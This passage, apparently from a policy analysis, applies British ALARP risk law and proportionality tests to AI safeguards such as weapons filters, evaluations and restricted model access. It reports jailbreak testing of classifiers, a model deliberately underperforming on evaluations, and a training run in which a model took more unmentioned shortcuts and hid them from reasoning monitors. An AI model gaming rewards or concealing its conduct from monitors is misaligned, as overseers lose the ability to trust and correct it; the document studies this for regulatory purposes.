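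There may be no good practice to follow for a new technology, and the company then has to work through the problem from first principles. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, summed this up in two questions for operators of chemical sites: what more can I do to reduce the risks, and why have I not done it? The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still uses almost the same questions in its *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. ONR does not let a company reject a measure because it cannot afford it, and it holds large and small operators to the same standard. If the AI Office followed that rule, a start-up could not defend a weak filter by saying that only Google can afford a better one.

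### Three bands of risk

HSE also sorts risks into three bands, which it developed for nuclear power stations after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. It later reported that regulators were increasingly applying the approach to other major industrial risks. Its 2001 document *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the boundaries between the bands by a person's yearly chance of being killed.

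| Band | Yearly chance of death for one person | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above about 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, or stop |
| Tolerable | Between the other two bands | Show that the risk is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below about 1 in 1 million | Follow good practice |

Regulators use the bands mainly to decide where to direct their attention. ONR stresses that the legal duty to reduce risk applies in all three. A plant can therefore have done everything reasonably practicable and still pose an unacceptable risk. An AI developer that has no affordable safeguards left to add could be in the same position.

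No court has fixed how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and HSE has no formula for it either. Its inspectors use rules of thumb that go back to the Sizewell B inquiry. For risks to workers, a company may have to accept costs up to three times the benefits before it can refuse a measure. For risks to the public, the factor is about two when the risk is low and ten when it is high. Under UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a company need not adopt a measure if its cost divided by its benefit is larger than the chosen factor.

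### An invented example

The developer's figures in this example are invented. Its virus filter misses 10 in every 100 dangerous requests. With that filter in place, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone uses the model to start an outbreak, which would kill 10,000 people. On average, that is one death a year.

A better filter misses only one request in a hundred. If the risk falls in proportion to the missed requests, it prevents 0.9 deaths a year on average. HSE's chemical-site guidance valued the prevention of one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so €2 million is a reasonable round figure. The benefit is worth €1.8 million a year. The better filter costs an extra €9 million a year, including the business the developer loses when the filter blocks legitimate researchers.

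The cost is five times the benefit, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the filter, as would ALARP with a factor of two. With a factor of ten, the developer would have to install it. A third filter might miss only one request in a thousand and cost another €9 million a year. It would prevent a further 0.09 deaths, worth €180,000, so its cost would be fifty times its benefit. The developer could refuse it under any of HSE's factors, so ALARP with a factor of ten requires the second filter but not the third.

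The answer depends heavily on the chance of an outbreak, as the figures for the second filter show.

| Assumed yearly chance of an outbreak with the old filter | Yearly benefit of the second filter | Cost divided by benefit | Required with a factor of 2? | Required with a factor of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | €18 million | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | €1.8 million | 5 | No | Yes |
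| 1 in 100,000 | €0.18 million | 50 | No | No |

HSE expects companies to run this kind of check, called a sensitivity analysis, particularly when they want to show that a measure is not reasonably practicable. A company can rely on a conclusion that holds under every plausible assumption, but the conclusion in this example does not hold under all of them.

### Challenges to ALARP in Europe and Britain

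The European Commission once tried to have the British standard declared unlawful. An EU directive of 1989 obliges employers to ensure workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work" and allows exceptions only for events such as unforeseeable circumstances beyond the employer's control. The Commission argued that Britain had added an exception by excusing employers when a precaution was not reasonably practicable. *“Reasonably practicable” clause flouts the framework directive*, from the European trade unions' research institute (ETUI-REHS), took the same view before the court ruled. It opens with two British road workers who died when their lighting tower, which could extend to 9.1 metres, touched power cables 7.5 metres above the ground.

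In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-127/05, 2007), the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's challenge to a British clause on employers' safety duties. The directive obliged employers to provide a safe workplace, but it did not make them liable for every accident regardless of fault. The Commission had also failed to prove that the clause weakened the duty. After this ruling, a regulator can't dismiss ALARP as foreign to EU law. But the ruling doesn't establish that Article 55 of the AI Act contains the same standard, because the court was interpreting a directive on employment and relied partly on the Commission's lack of proof.

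ALARP has also been criticised in Britain. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* points out that *Edwards* was a compensation claim that predates the 1974 Act. In 2011, in a case about noise in knitting factories, Lord Mance of the UK Supreme Court called the requirement of gross disproportion an unjustified gloss on a law that mentions only what is reasonably practicable. HSE has kept the requirement. If HSE instead required a safety measure only when its benefits exceeded its costs, the developer in the invented example could keep its old filter whenever the chance of an outbreak was 1 in 10,000 or less.

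The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the UK government had asked to review nuclear regulation, reported complaints that companies and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable" in a way that encourages excessive caution and adds cost and delay. Its final report proposed that the government, rather than individual regulators, should define how much risk is tolerable, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) expects consequences for safety law well beyond the nuclear industry. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government has accepted all the recommendations and expects to finish the reforms by the end of 2027.

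The British argument is about which public body should set the tolerable level of risk. Under the Code, the companies set it.

### Applying ALARP to AI

ALARP works well when people can count an AI system's mistakes. In *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), including co-authors from HSE, tested a model that looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. Across 246 images, it recognised all 60 welds with the most costly type of defect, but passed 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 porous ones as sound. The researchers then combined these error rates with the costs of manual inspection (£350 per image), repairs and a later failure.

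With these figures, they could compare full automation with manual inspection and with a mixture in which the model refers the more serious defects to a human inspector. The best choice depended on what share of the welds were sound. If all the defects were cracks, for example, the mixture was best once more than about 87 percent of the welds were sound. The costs of failure were uncertain, but they came from leaks and ruptures, which engineers know from experience.

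A frontier model can do an enormous range of things, and the worst harms people fear from it have never happened. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, nevertheless recommend ALARP for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They are responding to the problem that if a model has even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity of the harm, and therefore the risk, appears infinite. They think ALARP eases this problem because a developer may still release the model once the cost of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

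If the harm is infinite, removing even a tiny part of the risk has infinite value, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to adopt every safeguard that helped at all, and eventually withhold the model. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") can deal with existential risks only if the regulator puts a finite value on the harm or reaches its judgement without multiplying. British regulators treat the test as mainly qualitative, so they could take the second approach, but ALARP would then give them an orderly way to argue rather than a calculated answer.

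Feakins and colleagues are more persuasive about the order of work. In their example, a developer cannot remove everything related to weapons from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer adds another method to make the model less likely to comply. It then records the residual risk and decides whether to accept it. A regulator reading the record can see which safeguards the developer considered and where it stopped, which is what HSE's two questions are meant to reveal.

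ALARP also needs a level above which risk is unacceptable, and developers' own frameworks rarely set one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4 percent for how it sets its risk tolerance. The company promised not to tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" and to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level, but it did not define "severe harm". The evaluation recommended stating the maximum risk for each type of harm, ideally as a probability and a severity. A developer that did so would have the kind of upper limit that HSE sets for British industry.

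*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how AI companies diverge from established standards, which include ALARP among their methods. Many companies instead look at marginal risk, the difference between their model's risk and some baseline. The baselines vary between companies and can shift over time. If every company compares its new model with its rivals' latest models, each increase in risk can look small while the total keeps rising.

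A company's comparison with its rivals is sometimes valid, though. If attackers can get the same help from another company's model, a better filter on this one may prevent few attacks, and would then count for little under ALARP. But if every developer reasons this way, none of them installs the filter. The AI Office is better placed than any single company to solve this problem, because it can ask all developers for the same safeguard at once and judge the benefit of them all adopting it.

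### When nobody knows the accident rate

Without an accident record, HSE's inspectors would turn first to good practice. Regulators have formally recognised little of it in frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues identify the lack of industry standards as one of the main obstacles to safety cases for advanced AI. With so few frontier developers, "good practice" could easily mean whatever the others do. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not merely common practice. A weak filter would not be good enough just because every developer used it. The AI Office could start from the Code's list of example safeguards, but it would have to decide which of them a given model needs and how strong they must be.

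British regulators also use the bands for risks they cannot quantify, because the framework is meant to cover the whole range of risks, as European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* explains. This works at the extremes. If a filter costs a few thousand euros and blocks a known way of getting instructions for a pathogen, no one needs a probability to see that the developer should install it. In the middle, where the cost is high and the benefit uncertain, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Under the British rule, a developer that cannot estimate the benefit cannot show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to it, so it has to adopt the safeguard. But if the Commission has to prove in a fine case that the developer should have adopted the safeguard, the lack of an estimate works in the developer's favor.

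Attackers make the problem worse because they adapt to safeguards, unlike a mine roof. An attacker blocked by a filter will try other wordings until one gets through. Past failure rates are therefore a weaker guide to the future than they are in engineering, and Feakins and colleagues point out that safety and security have traditionally been separate fields with different methods. The invented example assumed that risk falls in proportion to missed requests, which could be badly wrong because a determined attacker may need only one success.

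### When the harm falls on outsiders

Most people who would die in an outbreak have no connection with the company whose model helped to cause it. ALARP can take them into account, because the 1974 Act covers everyone a business puts at risk. HSE's bands are harder to apply, because their boundaries are for the risk to one person, and a catastrophe spreads a small individual risk over a great many people.

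Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model creates a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year. But spread across the world's 8 billion people, it gives each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 80 million, which looks broadly acceptable because it is far below HSE's boundary of 1 in 1 million.

Safety specialists call the risk of many deaths at once societal risk. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues observe in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that HSE sets clear boundaries for individual risk but offers only guidance for societal risk. The 2001 document suggests that an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. HSE's chemical-site guidance extended this by assuming that the tolerable chance falls in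 inverse proportion to the number of deaths. For 10 million deaths, the limit would be 1 in 1 billion a year, and the invented pandemic's yearly chance would be 10,000 times that. HSE never intended the rule for catastrophes of this size, but the calculation shows that switching from individual to societal risk can move the same model from the safest band to the most dangerous one. The AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of harm at scale, which points to the societal measure.

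Safeguards also impose losses on people outside the company. When the filter blocks a vaccine researcher, the researcher loses time and patients may wait longer for a vaccine. ONR counts only the company's own costs, including its lost profits. Applied to AI, that rule would leave out the researcher's loss except where the developer lost a sale as a result, and would understate the burden of strict filters. The AI Office should include such losses, in line with recital 6 of the Code. It should list them separately from the developer's own costs, because a company that wants to save money on filters has an incentive to present its expenses as a loss to medicine.

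## How can a regulator tell whether a safeguard works and whether a lighter one would do?

A regulator needs measurements to judge whether a safeguard is suitable and necessary. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), written by AI Office staff and outside researchers, is the closest attempt so far to say what to measure. It applies the courts' proportionality test to evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. The AI Office has to decide how demanding the evaluations under Article 55 must be. The paper was published in *Science* and grew out of AI Office workshops. According to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), it expresses its authors' personal views and does not commit the AI Office.

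### Which evaluations a regulator may require

An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk in question. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria:

- Realistic: it reflects the conditions an attacker would face, such as incomplete information and unfamiliar system settings.
- Sensitive: it detects meaningful changes in performance. An evaluation that every model passes, or that every model fails, reveals little.
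- Specific: it concerns the risk under assessment, for example by testing the steps that a real attack would involve.
- Rigorous: it measures what it is meant to measure, gives reliable results and follows technical standards.

An evaluation can meet each of these fully or partly, and the authors leave how fully it must do so to case-by-case judgement. But they expect a minimum level of effectiveness, which is more than the UK Supreme Court required in *Shvidler*.

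For the necessity step, the paper divides burden into intrusiveness and resources. An evaluation is intrusive if, for instance, it requires giving outsiders access to sensitive parts of the model or interrupting the company's service. Resources include the work of designing an evaluation and fitting it into the company's systems, as well as the computing power, time and staff to run it.

The regulator can then plot every available evaluation on a chart by its burden and its effectiveness. Each method forms a curve because its burden and effectiveness depend on how many samples evaluators use. The Pareto frontier is the line through the points for which no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. An evaluation off this line fails the necessity step, since the regulator could learn as much with less burden. Every evaluation on the line passes, from the crudest to the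 most elaborate, so the regulator chooses among them in the balancing step.

In that step, Mougan and colleagues would consider how risky the model appears and how certain that assessment is. They would also judge the burden in light of the company's size, how it distributes the model, and how much it caused its own difficulties. Britain's nuclear regulator, by contrast, makes no allowance for small operators. The two positions are compatible if a start-up gets some leeway in how it tests its model but still has to make it as safe as a larger company would.

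The paper recommends starting with cheap evaluations, such as multiple-choice questions. If a model clearly fails simplified tasks, it is unlikely to manage real ones, and the evaluators can stop. If the result is unclear, the model scores too high for the evaluation to measure, or the risk looks greater than expected, they move on to realistic tasks with more time and tools, until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. Similarly, under Measure 1.2 of the Code, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations at chosen points in a model's life and investigate further if the results warrant it.

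Stopping tests after a model fails an evaluation is safe only if the model was trying to pass. A model that recognised the evaluation and held back would never reach the harder ones. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers such deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### Three ways to evaluate hacking ability

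Mougan and colleagues apply their approach to one scenario, in which a criminal uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three existing methods, which all give a model such tasks in a controlled environment.

HonestCyberEval takes few resources to set up and run. It plants flaws in software and gives the model a great deal of help by showing it the sections of code that contain them. Real attackers get no such hints, so a model's success is only weak evidence of danger, but a model that fails even with the hints is probably not much use to an attacker.

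BountyBench is closer to how security experts work and covers more stages of an attack, so it separates strong models from weak ones better and lets evaluators see where a model got stuck. But to run it, they have to connect several systems and pay for more computing.

CyberGym has the largest and most varied collection of flaws, and its size makes the results more statistically reliable. It tests the whole path from discovery to exploitation. It also appears to be the most expensive of the three.

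The authors conclude that some versions of each method cannot be matched by either of the other two at a lower burden. All three methods therefore pass the necessity step. A regulator could require HonestCyberEval first, and the more burdensome methods only if the early signs were worrying.

The case contains no figures for cost or information gained, so the frontier in the paper is only a sketch. The authors acknowledge that researchers still have to work out when two evaluations are "equally effective". One evaluation may be more realistic and another more rigorous, and both give uncertain results, so somebody has to judge whether the remaining difference matters. This gap is serious because the necessity step depends on that judgement.

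### Testing a safeguard instead of a model

The three methods measure how dangerous a model could be, but they cannot show whether a filter would stop anyone from misusing it. The four criteria can be adapted to tests that do. A realistic test uses people who keep trying after the first refusal, as attackers do. A specific test counts the dangerous answers they obtain. A sensitive test is hard enough that some attacks succeed, since two filters that nobody gets past look identical. In a rigorous test, both filters run on the same underlying model, and testers attack them with the same questions and the same effort.

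A regulator can start with easy tests, which can justify rejecting a safeguard but not approving one. A filter that fails an easy test, such as a collection of publicly known attacks, is plainly inadequate, but passing proves little because attackers adapt. By contrast, when a regulator uses easy tests to check a model for dangerous capabilities, a model that fails is probably harmless.

A filter also burdens more people than a demanding evaluation does, because it wrongly blocks some users, whereas the expense and trouble of an evaluation fall mostly on the developer.

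### Two generations of one filter

Anthropic has published figures on all of this for its Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI programs that screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on a written set of rules, the "constitution".

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version of the safeguard raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals. It also added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model.

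A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a filter of that older type with three newer designs. Anthropic paid outside testers to try to get answers to eight questions about such weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a serious flaw if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

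| Filter | Computing cost (older type = 100) | Serious flaws found | Attempts | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Refusals per million real requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older type | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 730 |
| Single filter that reads answers together with questions | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 380 |
| Two filters in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 360 |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 500 |

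The final version uses so little extra compute because its first stage reuses signals that the main model already computes. This stage screens every conversation and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5 percent of traffic, to a separate program for further checking.

The second and third rows are close to a textbook example of the necessity test. The two filters in sequence allowed serious flaws at practically the same rate as the single filter, refused slightly fewer requests and cost less than a fifth as much. On these figures, a regulator could not justify requiring the single filter.

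Other measures give mixed results. Testers took 33 hours on average to find a serious flaw in the two-filter system, less than for the single filter. Against the single filter, one attack produced answers to all eight questions. No paid tester managed that against the two-filter system, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Whether the cheaper system looks equal, weaker or stronger therefore depends on the measure and on who does the testing.

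The final version of the new filter beats the older type on every measure in the table, but the evidence on serious flaws is weak. Testers found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the older filter's rate. If the two filters were equally strong, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to the new one about one time in seven. To show with 95 percent confidence that the new filter was no worse than the older one's measured rate, testers would have needed about 160,000 attempts with no serious flaws, or about 250,000 with one. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because one tester's attempts build on each other.

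Further results point in the same direction. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding an attack that worked on all eight questions, whereas they found four such attacks on the older type. The comparison is imperfect because the filters protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards during the project. A regulator could still reasonably treat the final version as at least equal to the older one. No single number could settle this, so the regulator would have to weigh several kinds of evidence, as Mougan and colleagues expect.

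Refusal rates can also mislead when they are measured differently. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the final version refused 0.05 percent of requests, about a third less than the 0.073 percent refused by the older type. They also contrast the 0.05 percent with a figure of 0.38 percent from 2025, which suggests a reduction of almost nine tenths, but the 2025 figure comes from a different sample and counts conversations instead of requests.

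A low overall refusal rate can also hide a high rate among particular users. The researchers found that the final version's first stage, when used alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate programs did. Five hundred refusals in a million requests would hardly affect the public, but they could be a serious obstacle if most fell on a few thousand vaccine researchers. The AI Office should therefore ask for the refusal rate among scientists as well as the overall rate.

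The final version cuts the computing cost of running the two filters in sequence by seven eighths, but it refuses 140 more requests per million. A developer that counts only its own expenses will prefer it. If the regulator counts users' losses separately, both options stay on the frontier, and the regulator has to weigh the extra refusals against the savings.

### How a cheaper filter changes what is necessary

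At the start of 2025, a developer could object that a filter would add almost a quarter to the cost of running its model. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that cost and refusals had limited the practical use of the early version of their filter. If the older type of filter in their comparison cost about as much as that early version, the final version adds less than 1 percent to the running cost.

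A regulator can no longer demand the expensive type of filter, because a lighter one appears to work at least as well. But a developer without any filter can no longer use its best argument, that a filter costs too much. Suppose that under ALARP a filter's computing cost was fifty times its benefit, so that the developer could refuse it under any of HSE's factors. If the same benefit were available at 3.5 percent of that cost, the cost would be less than twice the benefit, and the developer would have to install the filter even for a low risk to the public.

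The Code supports this reading. Recital 1, in the Future of Life Institute's text, says that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Recital 6 says that a developer's method advances the state of the art if it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently, and that such a method deserves consideration for wider adoption, so one company's invention can raise the standard for its competitors.

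However, competitors cannot buy the final version, because its first stage reads the internal signals of one specific model. Each developer has to train its own and test it again, and the AI Office would have to allow time for that. The Office would also have to revisit its earlier decisions, since a finding in early 2025 that such filters cost too much would have been out of date a year later.

### When only the indicator improves

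Models in training sometimes earn high scores through shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a check without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon about a small training run that did not contribute to any product. The run penalized shortcuts that the model admitted in its written reasoning. Over the course of the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent. Anyone who judged the penalty by that figure would have concluded that it worked.

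Google also found that features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions during the run. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often.

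The passage gives no figure for actual shortcuts in the comparison run, so the 26 percent increase might have happened without the penalty. But the numbers don't show that the penalty reduced shortcuts, and a safeguard with no demonstrated benefit fails the suitability step, however small its burden. The penalty also had a hidden drawback, because people who monitor models by reading their reasoning would have caught fewer shortcuts.

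This was a single small run, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a frontier model. Still, Google noticed the problem only because it checked the solutions as well as the reasoning. A regulator should ask for at least one measure of harm that the safeguard does not act on directly. For a virus filter, that means having experts check whether testers obtained usable instructions. The number of blocked requests is a poor guide, because a drop could mean either that attackers have given up or that the filter is missing more of their requests.

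### From restricted access to a filter

In 2026, Anthropic moved from a very heavy safeguard to a lighter one for models of similar ability. In April, its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists CyberGym among the evaluations on which the model was well ahead of its predecessor. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

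Anthropic said it eventually wanted to offer models of this class to everyone, but first needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), explaining that it was meant to give the software industry time to prepare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

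On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but more safeguards. Filters screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the requests they flag. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

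Sending a flagged request to a weaker model is milder than refusing it, because a user flagged by mistake still gets an answer, often a good one. Two filters with the same number of false alarms can therefore impose quite different burdens, so a regulator needs to know how much each false alarm affects the user as well as how many there are.

Releasing Fable 5 with safeguards was clearly a lighter measure for the public than the April restriction. Almost nobody could use a model of this class under that restriction, whereas anyone could use Fable 5 for most purposes. Biologists gained the least. Anthropic admitted that its safeguards were too broad and that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to the weaker model for the time being. Silicon Canals reported that these included routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer. Biologists were still no worse off than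 in April, when they had no access.

The release did bring one new burden. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including that of business customers, to help it detect attacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some of their test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some testers withheld confidential prompts because of the data retention. This also affects the AI Office, which relies partly on outsiders to learn how good a model and its safeguards are.

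It is harder to say whether the filter was as effective as restricted access. One outside partner tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known ways of evading safeguards, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. In a more demanding test, participants in a public bounty programme spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and did not find one. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, made progress towards one in a brief first session, so the protection looked less complete against more expert testers.

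Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them slow and difficult enough that it can catch attackers before they do large-scale damage. Restricted access stops most attackers before their first attempt, although they could still steal the weights or misuse a partner's account. If a court strictly required the filter to prevent misuse as well as restricted access does, the evidence would not meet that standard.

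Whether a lighter safeguard would do also depends on the aim. If Anthropic had wanted the lowest possible risk of misuse, it would have had to restrict access indefinitely. If it wanted to give defenders a head start and then keep misuse at an acceptable level, a good filter could be enough after the head start. Two months is a short head start, though, and the 10,000 flaws found were not necessarily repaired. Anthropic set the acceptable level itself when it called the new safeguards robust enough for a general release. As in *Lumsdon*, the choice of that level largely determines which safeguards are necessary.

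Anthropic did not yet have an adequate filter in April, so the later filter does not prove that the restriction was unnecessary then. But a regulator could ask whether the company should have started work on one sooner. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem by moving staff from other teams.

### A better filter that may prevent little harm

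Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models because of US export controls, and it did not restore global access to Fable 5 until 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The US government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an additional filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

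Anthropic had meanwhile tested how much the technique helped attackers. Several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws, and every model it tested could write the one attack demonstration that Fable 5 had produced. If these results are right, the new filter burdened programmers and kept almost nothing from attackers. The 99 percent figure measures how often the filter blocks a technique, not how much harm it prevents. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, so a regulator would want to repeat the comparison with its own testers.

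Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score each jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The AI Office could use such a scale to compare filters by the severity of their flaws and not just the number, since a filter with ten trivial flaws may protect the public better than a filter with one grave flaw.

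### Why safeguards have to be compared as combinations

The filter on Fable 5 replaced the restriction for the general public, but Anthropic reserved Mythos 5, which lacks some of the filters, for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes the same limit for the later Mythos 5.1. In October the company introduced three levels of access for security professionals whose legitimate work the filters would block. The filter can be strict for the public partly because vetted experts can get access another way. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google similarly offered Gemini 4 Argon first to selected cyber defenders.

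Anthropic protects Fable 5 with filters, trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. It calls this approach "defense in depth". Each safeguard is imperfect, but an attacker has to get past several.

How much a second safeguard adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two filters each miss ten in a hundred dangerous requests and their mistakes are unrelated, only one request in a hundred gets past both. If both miss the same ten, the second filter adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that their first stage, which used little computing power, and a separate program made fairly different mistakes, so the pair caught many more attacks than either could alone. Two separate programs made more similar mistakes, and that pair improved much less on either program alone, even though it used more computing power.

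A safeguard that performs badly alone can work well as part of a system. The first stage of Anthropic's final filter flags about 5.5 percent of traffic, so refusing every flagged request would block about 55,000 in every million. Because a second stage checks those requests, the system refuses only 500. A regulator that assessed the first stage separately would reject it for blocking far too many requests, and would therefore rule out the least expensive system to run of those compared.

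Judging safeguards one at a time can even lead a developer to drop all of them. If a developer has three safeguards and any two would keep the residual risk acceptable, each one seems unnecessary because the other two are enough. The developer could drop all three on that reasoning and be left with no protection. A regulator avoids this mistake if it asks whether another complete package of safeguards would protect the public equally well with less burden.

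Reducing the burden of one safeguard can also increase the burden of another. Anthropic uses the data it keeps for 30 days to find attacks that extend over many requests and to identify false alarms. If a regulator forbade this retention to protect business customers' privacy, the company might need a broader filter, which would block more of biologists' legitimate work. Safeguards can also weaken each other, as when penalizing a model for shortcuts it admits to makes its reasoning harder to monitor.

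No one can test every package of safeguards, because just ten that can each be switched on or off produce 1,024 combinations, before anyone adjusts how strict each one is. The AI Office could instead ask for data on the developer's current package and a few realistic variations, such as a cheaper filter, a stricter filter or vetted access for scientists. For each, the developer would report the successful attacks, the false alarms among ordinary users and specialists, and the running cost. Mougan and colleagues ask researchers to document evaluations in much the same way, so that others can compare them.

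### How open weights remove alternatives

Once anyone can download the weights, the developer loses most of these safeguards. It can no longer screen requests, pass them to a weaker model, keep records or vet users. It also cannot add a better filter three weeks after the launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It has to rely mainly on what it did before the release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data and teaching the model to refuse, though users can undo the refusals with a little fine-tuning.

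The necessity step is different for models released with open weights. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can choose among many combinations of safeguards between unlimited access and none, but a developer that releases the weights may have no option in between. If cleaning the data and training the model to refuse do not reduce the residual risk enough, withholding the weights may be the only adequate measure left. A regulator can therefore justify a severe demand more easily against an open release, because no milder measure would work equally well.

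The developer still has a choice, because it could offer the same model through its own servers, with filters. Mougan and colleagues would consider a company's distribution strategy and any constraints it has imposed on itself when they weigh its burden. A company that could have kept the milder options open therefore has a weaker case if it complains that it was left no choice.

Access through a server does not fully replace an open model, though. The testers who withheld confidential prompts from Fable 5 could have used them freely on a model running on their own computers. Researchers can also study and modify an open model in ways that no company's server allows. These losses belong in the balancing step, where they may outweigh the added protection if the model is not very dangerous.

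For open weights, the developer and the AI Office have to compare the packages before release. A regulator can ask for a better filter if it finds the current one too weak, or let the developer relax it if it finds it too strict, but after an open release neither correction reaches the copies people have already downloaded.

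## How can necessity be judged when the size of the risk is uncertain?

A safeguard is necessary only if the developer needs it to reach a certain level of safety. Tests can show that one filter against biological weapons stops more attacks than another, but not how many of the attacks that get through would end in an outbreak, so nobody can say with confidence how dangerous a frontier model is. A regulator that doesn't know how far a model is from the required level of safety can't easily tell whether a better filter is necessary.

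Uncertainty about the size of the risk matters less when a developer wants to replace a safeguard with a lighter one. If a filter and its lighter replacement both miss the same one dangerous request in a hundred, the lighter one is enough, whether the yearly chance of an outbreak is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Uncertainty causes the most trouble when the regulator considers demanding more protection, because it then has to know how much harm the extra protection would prevent.

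### What exactly is uncertain

A regulator assessing the virus filter may be unsure of four things. It may not know whether the harm can happen at all, since a novice with perfect instructions might still fail in the laboratory. It may not know how likely the harm is, which depends partly on how many people would try. The severity is also uncertain, since an outbreak could kill dozens of people or millions. It may also not know how well the filter would stop a determined attacker.

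Each of these uncertainties calls for different research. Researchers can study whether novices do better at laboratory tasks with the model's help. Intelligence agencies know something about how many people want such weapons, and epidemiologists can model how a virus would spread. Paid testers can find weaknesses in the filter, but no amount of this testing would show whether a novice can grow a virus. If a developer reports only that the risk is uncertain, the AI Office should ask which of the four uncertainties it means.

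### An antibiotic in animal feed

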